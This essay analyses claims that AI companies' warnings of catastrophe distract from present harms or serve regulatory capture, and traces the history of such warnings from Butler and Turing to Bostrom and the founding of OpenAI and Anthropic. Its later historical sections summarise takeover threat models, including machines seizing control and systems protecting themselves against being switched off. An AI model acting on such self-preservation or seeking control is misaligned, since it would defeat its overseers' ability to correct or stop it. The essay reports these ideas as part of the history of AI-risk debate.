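Evaluations test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and companies promise to add safeguards if it has. Yew and Judge think the companies are inconsistent because they present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but call the science too young to support binding law. In 2024, Amodei wrote of a Californian safety bill that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

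Alignment means training a model to behave as people intend. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, one model checks another's answers against written principles. According to a European Parliament document, this "ensures" that the AI follows the rules. Yew and Judge fear that such language will replace human oversight, hide the workers the systems still depend on, and make it harder to determine who is liable when something goes wrong.

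Yew and Judge do not claim that these methods fail to protect people. Both are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which does safety research, so they are not hostile to the field. But of these methods, only evaluations and alignment have much to do with catastrophe. Google would have benefited just as much from its uses of encryption, decentralised training and the open-source exemption if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

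Yew and Judge's account of evaluations also undermines Kayser-Bril's contrast with tobacco. He says that technology companies still plead for more research when their social media is accused of being addictive, "except when it is about AI". But Amodei's point that the science is young comes close to the same plea. An AI company can evidently be alarmed about future systems and also ask for patience with the law under discussion. Carpenter and Moss would call the result corrosive capture if the plea succeeded and left the public worse off. Yew and Judge show that companies made the plea, but not that it worked.

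### The argument in steps

Critics usually make the distraction charge in interviews and opinion pieces, where it is hard to tell which facts it rests on. Swoboda and colleagues therefore rebuild it as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; (d) political leaders aim their bills at future AI.
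2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose but see no evidence that the warnings caused the rise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in the debate, but so are academics and campaigners, and tobacco and energy executives dominated the debates about their industries by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues also find little sign that companies consistently turn the conversation to the future. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, for example,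 Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. The researchers think the evidence on legislation counts against the charge. In the same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can spread to others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing about a system that escapes control. Overall, they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

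One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their reconstruction also makes the critics' case harder to prove than necessary, because it ties the conclusion to four effects when one might be enough. If legislators spent their time on future systems at the expense of present ones, the critics would be right even if the warnings had never attracted any money. The Gemini case shows only that a company reacts when its own product embarrasses it, which it could do while still talking about extinction in every hearing. The California examples are more relevant, but they come from one state in one year.

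### A direct test

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on record in advance so that they could not choose a convenient question afterwards.

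Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

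The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who had read the existential headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of immediate harm, by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third study. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

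One estimate, from the May study, supports the critics. Headlines about existential risk lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. When Hoes and Gilardi asked again in June with more people, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.11 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

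*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes, who called the warnings "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, draws a milder conclusion. In the University of Zurich's press release, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

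Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured what citizens worry about, and the critics are at least as concerned with how legislators, editors and funders behave. A committee has to divide its time between two dangers, even if a participant can give both the top rating. The participants also read five headlines once, whereas the charge concerns years of coverage. Still, the critics have often said the public is being distracted, and that part of the claim now looks weak.

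Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign groups, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They report that talk of lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raises concern more than talk of extinction does. They recommend that campaigns focus on these nearer harms because warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Such warnings would therefore be a poor way for a company to distract people from the threat to their jobs.

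### Legislators' time, news space and money

The clearest case of displacement is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally takes up global dangers, as climate summits discuss warming and leave habitat loss to others. That is reasonable, but the three round tables still took time that could have gone to discrimination and other present harms.

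Present harms have received more attention in national and local politics. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Luccioni and LaCroix write that panic about hypothetical risks paralyses efforts to deal with concrete harms. But concern about electricity, water and land has hardly been neglected. They also report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction over local objections, and that opposition to these centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026.

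News coverage is harder to judge. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines which found that alarmist stories about AI often have existential themes. Showing displacement would require counting stories over several years and finding that those about present harms declined as those about existential risk increased. An extinction story might just as easily replace a story unrelated to AI.

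Some grants for work on present harms have grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Funding therefore didn't collapse after the warnings. The warnings could still have slowed its growth, or could reduce it later, since foundations can take longer than a few months to change their priorities.

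### More regulation, with other authors

Progressive and libertarian critics distrust the same meetings between AI executives and governments, but they disagree about the remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who treats regulation as an obstacle to progress, with the research philosophy of DAIR, Hanna's institute. DAIR wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities and those communities to be able to refuse a harmful system even when it works.

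A progressive who finds OpenAI's influence in a bill would remove the influence, still regulate the same subject and probably make the duties stricter, whereas a libertarian would usually drop the bill. Noah (2026) takes the progressive position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in The New Republic, calling President Trump "a fool" for saying that AI needs no regulation and warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanna and Bender want policymakers to turn to scholars and activists who have pushed back against the hype, and they distrust academic groups that get a disproportionate share of their funding from the industry.

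## The libertarian charge: safety rules shield large firms from rivals

Libertarian critics expect a safety law to help companies such as OpenAI, which can afford to comply more easily than start-ups. But many people who seek no benefit from the industry also support such laws. The critics explain this support with a model by the economist Bruce Yandle.

### Yandle's model

In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed rules that American agencies were proposing. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew quite a bit, and some of the affected industries were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), published while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission.

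The name "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them too, because they had no legal competition for one day a week. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

The Baptists give politicians a moral reason they can state in public, while the bootleggers "grease the political machinery" with part of the profit they expect, as Yandle put it in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). He thought that lasting regulation needed both moral appeals and campaign contributions. After the law has passed, the Baptists still help the bootleggers by watching for bars that open on Sunday, so the bootleggers don't have to.

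Two groups that want the same law can lobby for it separately and never meet, and a Baptist might be horrified to learn that bootleggers were on his side. So the absence of a secret agreement between safety campaigners and AI companies doesn't refute the charge.

Baptists might also support a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, because they want to limit competition without reducing drinking. Yandle therefore expects the bootleggers' influence to show in the details of a rule, such as stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, "grandfather" clauses that exempt existing firms, and requirements to install a particular technology when a limit on pollution would do. A firm that already uses the technology, or owns the patent, does not want its rivals to find a cheaper way to meet the limit.

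His best example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, for which he cites a book by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler. The act required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly devices that remove sulphur from the smoke. Even plants that burned clean coal from the western states had to pay for them, so western coal lost much of its advantage. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the East celebrated, and so did most environmental groups. Western miners and electricity customers had no reason to. The environmental groups were presumably sincere, and scrubbers do clean smoke. But the bootleggers gained from the clause requiring scrubbers, and the law could have pursued cleaner air without it. Yandle doesn't work out whether the public was still better off with the act than with no rule at all, which is what Carpenter and Moss would ask.

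### Sorting the people who warn about AI

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applied the Baptists-and-bootleggers model to AI on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. Guzman (2023) described his essay as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) says that the Baptists of AI believe in the danger so firmly that they would pass a polygraph test. It identifies the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen grants that the Baptists may even be right, but argues that they still provide cover for the bootleggers, who he says usually win.

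Andreessen's evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and he points out that the same banks are now much larger. But their size doesn't show that they shaped the law, or that they would be smaller without it.

Andreessen also broadens Yandle's definition of a bootlegger, which is someone who profits from the rule itself. He adds people whom universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay "to attack AI", and says that anyone with a salary or grant for fostering panic is "probably a Bootlegger". A researcher paid this way may profit from alarm, but he would gain nothing from a law that restricted competition in AI, because his employer sells no AI. By Andreessen's definition, nearly everyone who studies the danger for a living is a bootlegger, which leaves only amateurs as Baptists. In marginal notes on the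 essay, Alan Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links for paid attacks on AI and found a report by Stanford researchers that identified many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern.

Yandle was more careful when he applied the theory himself, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. In May 2023, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license AI systems. Yandle thought this moral appeal might well be altruistic ("who can know?"), but that it also made Altman a potential bootlegger, because OpenAI could help set the standards that everyone else would have to meet. Yandle saw the same mix of moral appeal and possible self-interest in statements from Microsoft and Google.

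Besides licences, he worried that governments were moving toward endless cooperation with the industry, for example in "sandboxes", where companies test new systems together with regulators and advisers. Each company could learn what its competitors were developing while "government referees look on", and would have less reason to surprise them with something better. Under traditional rules, companies at least comply separately.

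Prices so far show no sign of such a cartel. R Street reports that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023. It regards this as a reason for suspicion, since companies that compete so hard have a strong motive to ask the state for protection. They do have that motive, but the falling price is evidence that they haven't yet obtained protection.

Large firms that tried to turn safety rules against their rivals would start with several advantages. R Street notes that they have already paid the fixed cost of organising themselves politically, and that they know more about their models than the legislators writing the rules. People who might found a competitor next year have no lobbyist. Dickinson adds the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a bad rule can bring large gains to a few firms, who will fight for it, while its cost is spread so thinly over the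 public that hardly anyone fights back.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, describes several motives for warnings of AI catastrophe in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. He says that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open-weight models. Others, he says, use the danger to attract investors, get attention or pose as saviours. A few may hope to sell help with complying with the new rules, and Ng alleges that a prominent backer of SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, had this kind of conflict of interest. Someone who sells compliance services would be a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, because the law creates the demand for those services.

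Ng also describes how a person might become an alarmist without planning to. The person gives a mild warning, receives praise, gives a stronger warning, and eventually feels obliged to stay consistent. This could happen, though praise could mislead an optimist in the same way. Ng says that motives are hard to guess, and that he would usually rather argue about what a policy would do.

On 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying on a massive scale and trying to capture the regulation of their industry. He warned that if the campaign of fear succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. He was replying to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and said that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition. LeCun gave the scientists and the executives the two roles Yandle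 describes, though he didn't use Yandle's terms. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar charge against Anthropic in 2025.

### Looking for the bootleggers

The model explains who supports a rule, not whether the rule is good. A Sunday closing law can reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers support it for profit. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by an economist who had served in several administrations, calls the pattern universal. If that is right, critics will find such coalitions behind good AI laws as well as bad ones, so the presence of one is little evidence of whether a law is good.

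In Yandle's original case, the bootleggers' profit was a sign that the law was failing, because it came from people who kept drinking on Sundays. But AI companies could profit from a safety rule that worked perfectly. If the rule stopped careless developers from training dangerous models, careful developers would have fewer competitors and could charge more. The public would then pay higher prices for greater safety, and whether that was worth it would depend on how large the danger had been.

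Critics who use the model seldom say what would count against it. Yandle holds that lasting regulation needs both groups, so critics who accuse a particular rule have to find a bootlegger. They should be able to name a company that would gain, the clause it would gain from, and something it did to get that clause. If the companies that could comply most cheaply all lobbied against the bill, and it exempted newcomers and applied only to the leading companies, the critics haven't found a bootlegger. They might reply that the companies' opposition was for show, or that the real bootleggers are hiding, as Yandle says they tend to. That may be true of some bills. But without a document or a witness, critics could say it of any bill, and no evidence could clear the people they accuse.

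Some proposals have no plausible bootlegger among the leading companies. R Street's examples of legislation inspired by safety fears include a power for governments to seize the assets of companies believed to be developing superintelligent AI. No frontier AI company would want that. R Street also lists a nationwide pause on building data centres, which is a less clear case. Yandle describes how limits on logging in federal forests, imposed to protect the northern spotted owl, drove up the price of timber in the early 1990s. Weyerhaeuser, which owned forests, earned 81% more in one quarter than a year earlier. Present owners of data centres could gain from a pause in the same way. But the largest owners are mostly the companies that want to build more, and local opponents have their own reasons for wanting a pause.

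The pause letter of March 2023 had thousands of supporters with moral motives, Yandle's "Baptists", and hardly any "bootleggers" who stood to profit. Elon Musk came closest to being a bootlegger, since he signed the letter and founded a competitor to OpenAI the same year, and a six-month pause could have helped him catch up. The laboratories did not pause. This fits Yandle's claim that a moral appeal alone is not enough, but the letter may also have failed because it asked companies to give up a great deal and nobody could make them.

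The model may also overstate the bootleggers' influence. Yandle's 1983 article explains regulation mainly through the actions of organised groups. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* objects that voters don't appear in the article at all, though it does mention them once or twice. In a Pew poll that R Street cites, 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, and only 25% rated the benefits as high. A legislator seeking re-election could support a safety bill just to please voters, without any money from an AI company.

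### From the risk of capture to a policy

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, published in the journal AI & Society, Metcalf (2025) acknowledges that researchers, politicians and the public support safety regulation, but argues for caution, saying the field has "enormous potential" for capture. The article describes the harms and injustices that captured rules would probably cause, and criticises a few proposals for preventing capture. It doesn't appear to have received a published reply.

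Metcalf defines capture as the use of regulation by powerful organisations "to unjustly enrich themselves". The word "unjustly" makes capture harder to prove than a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers, because the accuser must show both that a company gained from a rule and that it should not have. Even an enormous potential for capture does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for actual capture. That potential is a good reason to watch who drafts a safety bill and which firms its clauses favour, but a weaker reason to have no bill.

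Libertarians usually want more than caution, and their remedies are not very consistent with one another. Dickinson's preference for the ordinary courts has some support from Yandle, who wrote in 1999 that industries with national markets cannot build cartels around the common law, because judges are too unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. But the courts usually acted after the pollution had happened, and a lawsuit after an AI catastrophe would come too late.

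R Street wants insurers and voluntary bodies such as the Partnership on AI to set standards. It argues that competition between them would make capture less likely, because a careless standard-setter would lose customers. Yet AI companies helped found the Partnership on AI, and a body in which competitors meet to agree on rules is close to the cosy arrangement that Yandle fears, but without government oversight. Competition would also protect customers better than it would protect other people. Buyers can leave a developer whose safety standards fail them, but most victims of a catastrophe would never have been customers of the developer or its insurer.

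### What the accusers stand to gain

The people who make this charge also have money at stake. Andreessen ends his essay by saying he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI builders as they can, and Jacobs observes in his notes that the more AI succeeds, the more Andreessen earns. In December 2023 a16z led a funding round of about €385 million for Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models. Strict rules on such models could have hurt Mistral. But the press had also named a16z among the buyers of OpenAI shares in April 2023, so it might have gained from a cartel too. The newsletter Disconnect notes that the firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it turned to AI. That record is a reason to discount Andreessen's promises about AI, but it doesn't affect whether a licence would keep start-ups out.

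LeCun worked for Meta when he accused the three executives. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023 and stood to lose from restrictions on open weights. At the end of 2025 he left to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which pursues an alternative to language models, so he is now a newcomer. Ng runs AI Fund, which builds start-ups, and says he is "strongly pro open source". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, claimed in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia makes the chips that most developers use to train their models, and it sells more chips when more companies train models.

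Other accusers have no start-ups or chips to sell. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) describes a British parliamentary report which warned that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". The report cited evidence from both a16z and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that had rarely agreed with Andreessen. The institute feared that established firms would use their wealth to influence regulation and would distract policymakers "with far-off, improbable risks".

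In Yandle's terms, investors and campaigners against monopoly form a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists against regulation. The campaigners supply a public reason to distrust safety rules, and the investors have the money. Yandle's theory allows for this, because he observed that both regulation and its removal relieve some people and burden others.

Investors can make moral arguments too. Andreessen calls the development of AI "a moral obligation" to our children and our future. In a later essay that repeats his argument about Baptists and bootleggers, a16z says it built its policy and political programme to "stand up for builders and innovators". The firm invests in builders, so it stands to profit when they escape a costly rule, just as a large company may profit when the rule applies to them. Mehlman and Perault expected more unlikely alliances on both sides. They thought larger companies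 might work more closely with safety organisations, and libertarian think tanks might sign letters with progressive critics of monopoly.

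## The reply: the warnings are sincere and older than the companies

Critics from several camps suspect that talk of AI catastrophe spread because it suited the companies. Defenders of the warnings reply that experts with no tie to a frontier AI company are about as worried as the people who run one. They add that the executives were giving these warnings before they had companies to promote, and that a plot to win customers or friendly laws by frightening people would be foolish. The second claim is the easiest to test, because the executives left dated documents.

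The answer is also strong where it holds. If Altman feared superhuman machines before he had any idea of founding OpenAI, he didn't invent the fear to sell its products. That motive is even harder to attribute to the writers he learned the fear from, because most of them never had an AI company and the earliest wrote before there was an AI industry.

### From Butler to Bostrom

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter signed Cellarius. As Taylor and Dorin recount, its author was the young English writer Samuel Butler, who had read *On the Origin of Species* and was struck by how fast machinery was developing. He concluded that people were creating their own successors.

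In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture he gave in Manchester in about 1951, Turing questioned the common belief that a machine cannot think for you. He proposed a machine that would learn from experience, with a teacher who could reward or punish it using two keys. He expected such machines to overtake us quickly, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and he offered no remedy for this. He also thought that intellectuals would oppose the project for fear of losing their jobs.

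Turing's machines take control because they are cleverer than we are, but the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine could do harm just by following a badly chosen instruction. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it.

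In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that the technology for superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He doubted that anyone could prevent this, because even if every government feared the result, each advance would bring such an advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

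The modern arguments date from the 2000s. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, an attempt to design a machine that would keep humane goals while it rewrote its own code. He later called it "horrible". In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the planet into paperclip factories. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if it is switched off. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made these arguments widely known. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the book became a bestseller, and its thesis is that true AI might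 be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons.

There was little money in the early warnings. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Both groups needed donors, which could have given them a reason to raise alarm, but that motive can't explain the warnings of Turing and Wiener, which predate the AI companies.

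Turing cites Butler, Good knew Turing, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book, so the long history of these warnings doesn't show that many people reached the same conclusion independently. The executives' agreement with this tradition is evidence of where they got their opinion, but only weak evidence that the opinion is right.

### What the executives said first

In 2013 Dario Amodei was doing postdoctoral research in biophysics at Stanford. On 27 October he met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, to discuss the institute's strategy. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, came too. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements along with a 62-page transcript.

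Amodei spent much of the day arguing that the danger was smaller than Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile and then, once it has the power, tiles the universe with smiley faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. They thought a system that confused a smile with happiness would have a very brittle model of the world and would break down before it became dangerous. More generally, Amodei suggested that an AI that worked well would also tend to be safe, because many potentially world-ending AIs would make disabling mistakes first. He also expected people to be able to inspect an AI's plans. When Yudkowsky imagined an AI that predicted the earth would be destroyed if anyone switched it off, Amodei said people should switch it off anyway.

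Amodei did accept parts of the case. According to MIRI's transcript, he agreed that a paperclip maximiser was logically possible, and that in some mathematical sense most possible AIs might be like that. He thought it was fairly easy to get people to act on safety problems, but Yudkowsky disagreed. So Amodei took the danger seriously before he had a career in AI or anything to gain from the subject, but in 2013 he didn't predict extinction. His alarm seems to have grown during his career. He is therefore an exception to the claim, made by some defenders, that company leaders gave exactly the same warnings before they had companies.

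Musk was blunter. In 2014 he called AI "our biggest existential threat", compared developing it to summoning a demon, and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He ran no AI company at the time, though he had invested in DeepMind, which he said was to keep an eye on it. By August 2015 he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on such risks. Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and asked him to tone down the warnings. According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg feared that lawmakers would come to think companies like Facebook could harm the world with AI.

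Altman's early statement is the most detailed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more likely threat, but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that a machine could kill us without hating us, just as we wash bacteria off our hands without hating them. It might simply want resources that people were using. He called the belief that such machines would never come, or were definitely very far off, "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

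In his next post, which *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence* reprints, Altman asked every government to regulate the technology and said that the United States would need a new agency to do it. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no outside connection, or get a person's approval each time the software improved itself. Groups that complied would receive generous research funding. Altman hoped that such rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". When he asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, he was returning to a proposal he had made eight years earlier. At the end of the 2015 post, he thanked Amodei ("especially Dario"), Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who had all been at the MIRI meeting, for reading drafts.

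### What ten months can prove

Altman published these posts in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding. One commenter under the reprint takes them as an honest record of his views because he had no "personal financial or reputational stake" in AGI at the time. This is mostly fair. OpenAI had no market to protect when he wrote them, and it began as a non-profit with nothing to sell for years, so Altman can't have been advertising its products.

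Ten months is a short time, though, for someone who starts companies, and Altman was already head of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. In May 2015 he emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first, and asked whether Y Combinator should start a project. The email became public through a later lawsuit. In June he told an audience that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, adds that Altman had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research, and that in President Obama's place he would have committed perhaps $100 billion to AI safety.

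Altman may therefore have already partly intended to tackle the danger himself when he described it in the February posts. He predicted in them that superhuman AI would probably come from a group of very smart people with a lot of resources, and by the end of the year he was assembling such a group. Nothing in the posts shows that he had this plan in February, and a founder thinking only of himself would hardly have asked for government inspection of his future laboratory. But the dates alone can't rule out such a plan. His borrowing from Bostrom, who was not planning a company, is better evidence of sincerity than the ten-month gap between the posts and the group's formation.

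Other executives also stood to gain enormously from AI but did not warn of extinction. In 2016 Zuckerberg called the fear of a takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that he never worried about the technology. If the prospect of gain were enough to make an executive talk about extinction, these four would have done so too. Altman, Musk and Amodei differ from them because they were already interested in the danger.

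OpenAI's founder had been giving these warnings before he needed to raise money, so that need would not explain his early warnings. A critic can still answer that it would explain why OpenAI gained more from the warnings than Microsoft and Amazon did. Those companies had large businesses to protect and did not need attention, while OpenAI was a young laboratory that had to raise money for a product nobody had seen.

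### Careful people should build it first

Many of the people who warned early about AI catastrophe wanted above all to avoid a race to build the technology. Yet people who shared their concern founded three of the companies now in that race.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. The next year, Legg told an interviewer for LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology. This did not reassure Musk and Altman, who announced OpenAI in December 2015.

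OpenAI's founders said they would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole and spread it as widely as possible, and Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that he wanted AI to be widespread. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander objected to this plan. He imagined an elite so afraid of one country monopolising atomic weapons that it sends every household instructions for building a cheap bomb, and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins. Anyone who believes, as Musk said he did, that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon has to explain why giving it to everyone would help.

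In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help. Keeping that promise would be credible evidence of good faith if OpenAI gave up its own lead to do so.

By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. In an interview that July he worried about what would happen as more organisations saw AI's power and joined in, and he hoped they could be made to cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to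 raise more money and how to win.

Amodei and about a dozen colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. In his account, they believed that language models would keep improving almost without limit as developers used more computing power, and that this made strong safeguards necessary. To conclude that they should found a company, they also had to believe that safety work needs access to the most advanced models, or that a careful competitor would make the others more careful.

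Fear of a careless leader helped produce one new competitor after another. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders lost confidence in OpenAI. Both groups may have been right, but the result was three rival laboratories, each with founders who had worried about the danger. Anyone who wanted careful people to reach AGI without the pressure of a race has reason to be disappointed.

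Some people in the safety movement have criticized its role in the growth of AI companies. In 2023 a commenter replying to Akash, in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, observed that the leaders in the race had all begun as safety companies and that ChatGPT had drawn billions into making AI more capable, and concluded that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race". Others fault effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, for being early funders and employees of two leading AI companies. *What just happened?*, a later critique from inside the field, complains that people who used such arguments about AGI were committed to "almost never calling out misuse of those arguments". It adds that very few of them discussed the AGI companies critically before ChatGPT.

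Good changed his mind much earlier. He opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention*, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

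### A sincere belief with a convenient conclusion

This history supports the view that the executives' fear is real but that they draw a conclusion from it that suits them, namely that they should be the ones to build the technology. This view falls between the accusation of a plot and the defence that the executives are simply sincere.

The reasoning is roughly that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, but somebody will build it anyway because no ban would hold, so it is better for careful people to build it first. People who consider themselves careful then conclude that they should build it, and that to stay ahead they need the best researchers, billions of dollars' worth of computers and products that pay for them.

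Executives' early statements are good evidence that they believed the first step. The second step, that somebody will build AGI anyway, is older than any of their companies, since Vinge argued for it in 1993. But each new laboratory that acts on it gives the others another reason to believe it. Self-interest can most easily bias the judgment that "we" are the careful ones, because few people are good judges of their own trustworthiness, and anyone who decides they aren't careful enough has to give up the money, the influence and a very interesting job.

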